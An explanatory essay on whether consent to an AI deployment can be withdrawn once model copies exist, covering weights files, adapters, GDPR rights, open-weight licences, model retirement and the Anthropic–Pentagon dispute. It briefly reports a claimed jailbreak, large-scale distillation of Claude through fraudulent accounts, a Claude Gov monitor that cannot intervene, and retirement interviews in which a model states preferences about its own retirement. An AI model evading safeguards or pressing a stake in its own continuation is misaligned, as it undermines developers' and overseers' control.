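# Can consent to an AI deployment be withdrawn once copies exist?

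## Consent, deployment and copies: what the words mean

Consent to an AI deployment is permission to make an AI system available for use. A person can give it for an imitation of their own voice or face, a company for a model it has built, and a public authority for a product on a market it supervises. Any of them may later want to withdraw it. For example, a voice actor may regret a contract, or a developer may find a dangerous fault in a model it has already published. How much they can still achieve depends mainly on where the system has spread by then. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own server, but nobody can switch off copies that thousands of strangers have saved to their own disks.

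People use "withdraw" for different acts, including closing a service, ending a licence, deleting a file from a website and retraining a model without someone's data. Some of these leave every existing copy working, and a person who asks for one may believe they have asked for another.

### Models as files

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer changes these numbers until the function reproduces patterns in the training data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Deploying a model means making it available for use. A developer can do this by running the model on a server or by giving others the file.

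A hosted model stays on a server that the developer or a partner runs, and users send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares four leading language models of early 2025. Two were open-weight (Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3), while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet private. Some developers also give a model's weights to a single customer under a private contract.

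The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space that each one takes up. A fairly small language model has 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each:

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes = 14 gigabytes (GB)

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A home connection of 100 megabits per second downloads that in about 19 minutes, and it fits on a cheap memory stick. At the same 2 bytes per parameter, the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, takes 810 GB, the figure Solaiman and colleagues report. Anyone with a copy can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 GB, possibly with some loss of quality.

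Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model at its original precision cost $300,000 or more, although a personal computer could already run a model of 8 billion parameters. The cost of hardware limits who can run a very large model, but it does much less to limit who can keep or share the file. A holder who cannot buy the hardware can rent it.

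People also modify copies as they pass them on. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, often on a modest number of examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a file as large as the original. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra weights, which might make an image model draw one particular face.

The best-known kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which produces small files. A model's weights are arranged in tables of numbers called matrices. Storing a changed version of a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns takes *d* × *k* numbers. LoRA stores only the change, as the product of two thin matrices, which takes *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers, where *r* is a small number that the trainer chooses. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, LoRA stores 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For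 a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, an adapter that changes two such matrices in each layer would hold about 4.2 million numbers and take up about 8 MB, less than a thousandth of the model's 14 GB. A larger *r* or more matrices would make the file larger. An adapter does nothing without the model it was trained for, but anyone can get that model if it is open-weight.

A prompt, the input that a user gives to a model, is smaller still. A page of instructions on how somebody talks (or a short recording, where a voice system accepts one) can be enough to make a general model imitate that person. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers abilities without copying the weights. Because distillation needs only outputs, it also works on a hosted model whose weights have never left the host's servers. Fine-tunes, adapters, compressed copies and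 distilled models are all derived versions. A digital replica, meaning an AI imitation of a real person's voice, face or manner, can take the form of an adapter, a prompt or a full model.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of releasing a model by how much control remains afterwards. A recipient of weights can copy and examine them without limit, and the release "cannot be withdrawn once it has been shared". A provider that only answers queries decides who may ask and can close the service, although users keep the answers they have already received. Solaiman and colleagues say the benefits of running a model locally include keeping access to the same version, depending on nobody else and being able to fine-tune without restriction. Each of these benefits to the user also makes it harder for someone else to take the model back.

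### Who gives permission, and for what

A person whose voice, face or data goes into an AI system consents to a particular company using it, normally for a stated purpose. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe such consent as a gateway that gives others access to something otherwise protected. They also point out that an AI system can easily be used beyond the stated purpose. In their example, a voice actor allows a text-to-speech company to use recordings for audiobooks. The same model that produces the audiobooks could also produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice, though the actor agreed to neither.

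A developer gives permission through a licence. For a hosted model, the licence covers little more than sending requests and using the replies. For open weights, it usually lets the recipient copy and run the file, and often modify and redistribute it, subject to conditions. The developer may license the model to one named customer or to everyone who accepts the terms. If it licenses the model to everyone, it does not know who most of its licensees are.

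A public authority's permission to put a product on a market covers supply within its territory. It does not guarantee that each user may keep the product. Often there is no formal permission, because the law lets suppliers sell without prior approval and gives the authority a power to intervene. In those cases, "withdrawal" is an order against something the authority had tolerated.

A single voice model can depend on all of these permissions, and withdrawing one does not cancel the others. If a voice actor ends her agreement with a company, the company's customers still have their licences on file. They may have lost the right to use the voice without knowing it, since a developer usually cannot license what it does not own.

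### Three grades of withdrawal

It is useful to grade withdrawals by what they do to copies that already exist.

- Future-only withdrawal: the permission-giver grants no new permission and supplies no new copies. Holders, meaning anyone who has a copy or a derived version, may go on using what they have.
- Stop-use withdrawal: holders must stop using their copies. They may still have the files.
- Erasure: holders destroy their copies, or somebody removes the effect of one person's contribution from them.

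Future-only withdrawal requires the supplier to change only its own conduct. Stop-use withdrawal requires someone to find the holders of the copies and have a way to make them stop, through a contract, a court or a technical switch. Without a switch, the holders must also comply. Erasure requires still more, because an outsider can't tell a deleted file from a hidden one.

The chance of erasing every copy falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If each of *n* holders independently deletes their copy with probability *p*, the chance that no copy survives is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99%, which is generous, that chance is about 37% with 100 holders and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because real holders do not act independently. Partial deletion can still help. With 1,000 holders, the same assumption leaves ten copies on average, and the voice actor is far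 better off than before if those ten people keep the file to themselves, though any one of them could undo this by uploading it again.

### One voice at three stages

Suppose a voice actor, Renata, records twenty hours of speech for a company that sells audiobook narration. She agrees to let the company build a model of her voice to narrate audiobooks. The company trains an adapter of a few megabytes for an open-weight speech model and keeps the adapter on its own server. Publishers send the company text and get back audio.

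While the adapter stays there, only the company holds it, and every grade of withdrawal is possible. The company can turn away new publishers, shut the voice off for existing ones, and delete the adapter along with its backups and the recordings. The finished audiobooks will remain, and so will her influence on any other model the company has trained on the same recordings, because deleting the adapter doesn't change other files.

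Some months later the company publishes the adapter on a model-sharing website, as her contract allows, and 4,000 people download it before Renata changes her mind. The company can take the page down, so future-only withdrawal still works. For stop-use withdrawal, it would have to reach 4,000 people whom it knows, at best, by their user names. If the licence allows the company to end the permission, it can remove the holders' right to use the voice, but their copies would still work. Erasure is now possible only for the company's own files and those of any holders who choose to cooperate.

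One of the 4,000 then trains the adapter further, on whispering and shouting, so that it can voice video game characters, and posts the result on another site under a name that does not mention Renata. The company can no longer carry out even a future-only withdrawal, because new copies come from a page it does not control. Renata never gave this stranger permission, so she has none to withdraw. She can object or bring a claim once she discovers that the fine-tune exists and who made it. Erasure would mean deleting the whole fine-tune, because its purpose is to reproduce her voice, and then seeking the deletion of whatever other people have built from it.

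The first download reduced her options the most. A week before publication, she could have achieved everything she wanted with one email to the company.

### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (European Union, 2016), sets the main rules for personal data in Europe. Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is whoever decides why and how to process them. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including storage.

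Under Article 7(3), a data subject may withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing based on that consent. The controller must tell people about this right before they consent, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If Renata consents in March, the company trains the adapter in April and she withdraws in September, the April training remains lawful. From September on, the company needs some other justification for anything it does with her recordings.

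Article 17, the right to erasure, requires the controller to erase data "without undue delay" when the data subject withdraws the consent on which the processing rests and there is no other legal ground for it. This duty does not apply to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. Another exception covers archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

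Two further provisions deal with data that have already left the controller. If the controller made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers processing the data that the data subject wants links and copies erased. If it disclosed the data to particular recipients, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". If the data subject asks, it must also tell her who those recipients are.

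Both duties require the controller to inform others, but neither requires it to retrieve the data. If Renata's company had given her recordings to two partner studios, Article 19 would require it to notify them, and she could then demand erasure from each studio that is itself a controller. If the recordings were on a public website, the company would have no list of recipients, and a notice on the page where they used to be may be about all it could reasonably provide. In terms of the three grades, the GDPR gives her stop-use withdrawal and, subject to the exceptions, erasure against the controller to whom she gave consent. She has to rely on notices and separate claims to reach anyone further along the chain.

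All of this assumes that personal data is involved. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that whether a trained model still contains personal data should be assessed case by case. This can be hard to establish after the fact. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a company that tests a model before release by checking whether an attacker could tell which records were in the training data, and finds no significant leakage. Then one person withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The test averaged over many records and has little statistical power for a single individual. If the company has since deleted the training data, nobody can repeat the comparison with and without that person's records.

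### Training without consent

The right in Article 7(3) exists only where consent was the legal ground. Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists five others: a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The EDPB notes in its opinion that no ground ranks above another. Renata's company might argue that it processes her recordings to perform its contract with her. If that is right, she has no consent in the GDPR's sense to withdraw and must look for a way out in the contract.

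In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the French regulator, the CNIL, expects controllers developing AI systems to rely "most commonly" on legitimate interests, because it is often difficult to obtain consent from very many people or from people whose data they collect indirectly. This is the regulator's judgement of normal practice rather than a count. The interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate to the benefit. Where people could not reasonably expect the use, the controller needs their consent. For example, the CNIL considers that an online coaching platform must ask its clients for consent before fine-tuning a chatbot on their conversations.

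Someone whose data a company uses on this ground has a right to object under Article 21, which is weaker than a right to withdraw consent. A person can withdraw consent without giving a reason, but to object they must point to their particular situation, and the controller may carry on if it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override theirs. A successful objection does lead to erasure under Article 17, but erasure can be difficult in practice. The CNIL warns that requests are difficult to pass on once a dataset or model is available as open source, and that honouring people's rights on a trained model is complex, "if not technically impossible".

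EU law may come to rely even less on consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and the member states settled their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the text would allow companies to train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, and would keep the right to object. Accounts differ on how much this would change. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the text clarifies the lawful ground for processing and that safeguards must be maintained. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads it as making nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with safeguards that would apply anyway. The text is not yet law.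 The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. If the text survives them, more people will have a right to object instead of consent they can withdraw.

The table below shows what each party that gives permission can achieve in practice for each kind of copy. This is often less than the law entitles them to.

| Who gave permission | Hosted model | Weights or adapter that others have downloaded | Derived version made by a stranger |
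|---|---|---|---|
| The person whose voice, face or data it uses | All three grades, if the company running the server complies; erasure is harder where the data also trained other models | Future-only, at the original source; stop-use and erasure only with holders whom the person can find and who comply | No permission to take back; an objection or legal claim against whoever made or shares it |
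| The developer that licensed the model | All three grades, by its own act; outputs already delivered remain | Future-only, by ending its own distribution; stop-use if the licence provides for it and holders obey; erasure only with their cooperation | Depends on whether the licence terms extend to derived versions; no technical control |
| The public authority that allowed it on the market | All three grades, by an order to an operator within its reach | Future-only, by an order to the supplier; recall of existing copies depends on holders | An order against anyone who supplies it in the territory, once identified |

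## Switching off models run by the developer or inside a customer's network

A hosted model is the easiest kind to withdraw, because whoever runs the server can shut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after the US government applied export controls. CNET reported that officials had claimed there was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic did not have to trace copies or ask anyone to delete files, and it still had the models when it later restored access.

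Export controls limit who may receive a technology, often by country or nationality. A provider that doesn't know where all its users come from can't be sure of blocking only those the controls exclude, so closing the service to everyone may be the only safe way to comply. Switching off a hosted model is quick and complete, but it also cuts off users who have done nothing wrong.

A customer can also cut off a hosted model from its own side. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military use, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how agencies responded. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately.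 By the end of the following week, the Treasury had no Anthropic models left in its systems. The President gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to stop. Replacing a model that other software depends on takes longer than blocking access to it.

### Retired models stay on file

Developers also routinely switch off old models, partly because each one they keep running takes up hardware. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so that they can test a replacement. Users of consumer apps have sometimes had much less notice.

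OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warm manner and others because they had built their working habits around it. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o again on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. (For every 100 million users, that is 100,000 people.) Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. The announcement covered only the app, and developers could still send requests to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

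OpenAI could reverse the first retirement so quickly only because it still had the weights. Retiring a hosted model is normally a stop-use withdrawal, in which the public loses access but the developer keeps the weights and could run the model again. Erasure would also require deleting the weights, their backups and any copies on a partner's servers.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on old models, the users who value them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses about how Anthropic develops and uses future models, though it did not commit to acting on them.

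In a trial of these interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Training shapes such answers, so it is hard to know how much they reveal about anything the model might want. The answers can still affect what a company does. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its app.

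Preserving a retired model helps users who miss it, but someone who wants their data out of it may want it deleted. If Renata's recordings had helped train a large speech model, retiring it would end public use but leave her contribution in the archived weights. If the developer has promised to keep the weights for as long as the company exists, it would have to break that promise or alter the archived copy to erase her contribution.

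### What survives the switch

Even if the developer deletes every copy of the weights, other people keep the outputs they saved, such as Renata's finished audiobooks. A program that a language model helped to write also keeps running, but one that sends requests to the model every time somebody uses it will fail.

When the US government turned against Anthropic, some government contractors were selling products with Claude inside them, and others were selling products they had made with its help. Trade associations told the Northern District of California that their members faced a compliance crisis, with no clear guidance on what to do about Anthropic-assisted work already embedded in their products. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Switching models solves the problem for a product with a live connection to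 Claude, but removing Claude's contributions from finished code requires rewriting it.

A prompt can also reproduce a model's manner after the model is switched off. A user who misses a retired chatbot can prompt a different model with saved conversations and a description of how the chatbot talked. This copies tone and habits much better than abilities, because the new model still has its own weights. The imitation may be enough for someone attached to the persona, so switching off the original achieves less than it seemed to for someone who wanted the persona gone.

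Distillation can carry over the abilities themselves. Suppose a developer sends an existing model a long list of prompts, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and saves its replies, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. It then trains a new model to make those replies as likely as possible, by adjusting the new model's weights to reduce this sum:

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*₂) − …

Here *p*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) is the probability that the new model assigns to the reply *y*₁ after the prompt *x*₁. A reply with low probability adds a lot to the sum, so training pushes the new model towards answering as the original did. After training, the new model runs without the original or the saved replies.

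In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability passed from one model to another.

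Anthropic can ban such accounts, a future-only withdrawal that stops the supply of new training examples. Neither a ban nor retiring the version of Claude that gave the replies would affect a model already trained on them. All three accused companies have published open-weight models. If abilities distilled from Claude went into any of those, they are now in files that anyone may have downloaded, even though Anthropic never released Claude's weights.

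### Claude on Pentagon networks

A customer can also run a model inside its own network. The developer then knows who has the model but does not control the machine it runs on. The best-documented example is Claude at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The federal court for the Northern District of California compared the protections on Claude Gov with those on commercial Claude. Commercial Claude is protected by training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts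 risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

That leaves the training and the policy. The policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses that the commercial one did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

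Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or read the prompts. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the matter. But the government offered nothing to rebut the declaration, and relied on its account of the testing in its own argument.

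If the Pentagon had used Claude for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had, it could have complained, ended the contract or gone to court, but the model would have kept working in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders proposed during negotiations in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two prohibitions. This arrangement would have depended on officials choosing to call.

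### The fear of a switch that did not exist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

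Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a three-day deadline. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Doing so would have overridden the developer's refusal of consent and left the licence terms with very little effect.

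Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or even shut it off. One of his reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not cite any step Anthropic had taken to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

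Michael's next declaration, a week later, no longer mentioned a shut-off and instead discussed the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Department's "true concern". This matters for withdrawal in general because the Pentagon's fear had shifted from the vendor taking back the copy in use to what the vendor might do to the next copy it needed.

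Meanwhile the Pentagon had started removing Claude. A memorandum of 5 March from its chief information officer (Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal gives 6 March) told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days. The ban also covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could remove the products, and Anthropic had no way to check whether they had. Counted from 5 March, the 180 days ended on 1 September, but more than three weeks later the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) still described removal as something the Pentagon could continue. Litigation had interrupted some of the government's measures, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the technical work takes.

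Meanwhile, the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

### Two rulings on one vendor

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of the US military code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the term more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under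 that act.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin held that the first statute was aimed at covert acts and hacking, and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She answered the argument about poisoned updates by noting that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and that many other technology suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. In her view, Anthropic differed from those suppliers because it had asked questions and criticised the government in public. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it due process. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, report that she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

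Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander might reasonably worry about this, but "control" can mean either a contractual right to object or the ability to interrupt an operation, and Anthropic had only the contractual right.

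The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. In explaining why, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the model might not work in the ways the government wanted and was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

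On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and that the majority held this requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." A company could therefore fall within the definition if it trains its model to avoid certain uses, even for reasons the judges were willing to call noble.

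Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." On this reasoning, a copy that nobody can change is safe from interference but soon becomes outdated, and the customer then needs a new version of Claude, which only the vendor can make. A vendor with no power over today's copy can therefore still affect what the customer will be able to do in a year.

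The first two steps are hard to dispute when developers release better models every few months. The third is weaker, because the Pentagon can test a new Claude before installing it, keep the old one if the new one refuses too much, or buy from a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors to choose from. But testing might miss a well-hidden fault, and if it reveals that a new model refuses certain tasks, it can't make the vendor supply one that doesn't. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break and avoid the delay of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

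Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about that, the ruling weakens any AI developer's ability to attach conditions to a military deployment, including conditions it could enforce only by declining to renew.

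The two rulings are compatible because they concern different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off the copies the Pentagon already had. The courts differed over whether influence on later versions was enough to make a vendor legally a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases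 since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. The second designation stands for now.

### Withholding the next version

A vendor in Anthropic's position can carry out a future-only withdrawal alone by declining to supply another model, but a stop-use withdrawal requires the customer's cooperation or a court order that the customer obeys. The customer can carry out either kind whenever it likes. For example, the Pentagon did not need Anthropic's help to order Claude off its networks.

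The vendor's refusal matters more when the customer badly needs the next model. An office that uses Claude to summarise documents could probably keep the same version for years. An intelligence agency whose rivals have newer systems would feel the loss much sooner, unless another company offered something as good. A refusal also cuts the customer off from corrections, because the only way to fix Claude is to replace it, so the old copy will keep whatever faults it began with.

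This is also a problem for the vendor. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a version running on a customer's classified network, it could only send a warning, offer a replacement and hope that somebody installed it, whereas it could switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. A remote switch would solve this, but a military customer alarmed by the idea of a vendor shutting down its software in wartime is unlikely to accept one.

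## Ending the licence on weights people have downloaded

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had its model, but a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download doesn't know most of the people who have them. Its main remaining control over those people is the licence.

In return for permission to use the model, holders often have to promise, for example, not to use it for fraud and to pass on the same terms with every copy.

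People use "revoking a licence" for three different acts. A developer may end one holder's licence because that holder broke the terms. It may revoke the licence for everyone, including people who followed the terms. Or it may publish its next model on new terms, which takes nothing away from people who have the old one. Many licences allow termination for breach, and any developer can change the terms for its next model. Far fewer licences let the developer revoke them for everyone at will.

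### When a developer can end a licence

Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for ordinary software, is the most common licence on popular open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts it on 223 of the top 500. The licence grants an "irrevocable copyright license", as IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) explains, and a patent licence that ends if the licensee brings certain patent lawsuits.

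Other developers have written their own terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contain the same termination clause. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern the Gemma models released before April 2026. OpenRAIL is a family of licences that allow free use except for listed purposes, such as giving medical advice. The version in the table is CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which came with the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022.

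| Licence | When the developer can end it | What the holder must then do | Control from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Never, apart from the patent licence | Nothing; the copyright permission continues | None |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | When the holder breaches any term; it also ends automatically if the holder sues, claiming that Llama infringes their rights | Delete the "Llama Materials" and stop using them | None |
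| Gemma terms | When the holder breaches any term | Delete all copies of Gemma and "Model Derivatives", and stop using and distributing them | Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaches the terms, "remotely or otherwise" |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Never, for the copyright permission | No duty to delete | The licensor may restrict use that breaches the terms; holders must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

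None of the four lets the developer revoke permission from people who have kept to the terms. The MIT licence, which covers another 63 of the top 500 models, has no terms on whether it is permanent or how it can be ended. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who grants a free licence can revoke it when the text doesn't cover the question. Someone who had built a product on the model would have a strong objection to losing the licence.

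The clauses on remote restriction give developers little control over downloaded copies. A Gemma file on a laptop has no connection to Google, so Google can restrict the model's use remotely only if the holder runs it on a service that Google controls. OpenRAIL's clause about the latest version would let a developer that had fixed a dangerous fault point to a duty to move to the corrected model. But a holder who ignored the request would still have a working copy of the old one.

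The Gemma terms come closest to letting Google revoke a licence at will, though indirectly. They forbid the uses listed in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google reserves the right to update "from time to time". Google could therefore ban a use that it allowed when somebody downloaded the model, then end the licence for breach if that person continued. But a court might not hold people to a rule that Google added later and never told them about.

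### New terms for the next model

On 2 April 2026, Google published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma model released under that licence. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), people had downloaded earlier Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. Those models remain under Google's own licence, so Google can still end the rights of a Gemma 3 user who breaks its terms, but it has given up that power over Gemma 4.

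Meta did the same in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology organisation OpenUK, called the model "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead tightened its terms. Its Kimi K2 model came with a lightly modified MIT licence, which required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. In July 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the licence for Kimi K3 was no longer labelled "modified MIT" and was more restrictive. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. This makes K3 more expensive to build on,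 but the same company can go on selling access to K2 under K2's terms.

Google said it chose Apache because of what builders want, including "clarity" about their rights. A business that spends a year fine-tuning a model needs to know that it will still have permission to use it, so a developer can make its model more attractive by giving up the power to withdraw that permission. This may also help explain how widely OpenRAIL licences are used. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found licences of this type, which list banned uses, on 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) put the share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The two studies may have counted slightly differently, but the difference between their figures is large.

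### Does anyone own the weights?

So far I have taken for granted that the developer has something to license. That is uncertain, and the uncertainty matters most for holders who got the file from somebody else:

1. Copyright lets its owner stop anyone from copying a work without permission, including people who have never dealt with the owner.
2. If copyright does not cover weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and a developer that ends its permission takes nothing away.
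3. The developer then has only a contract, meaning the promises that a recipient made when accepting the terms.
4. A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Someone who got the weights from a third party, and never accepted the terms, has not promised to delete anything.

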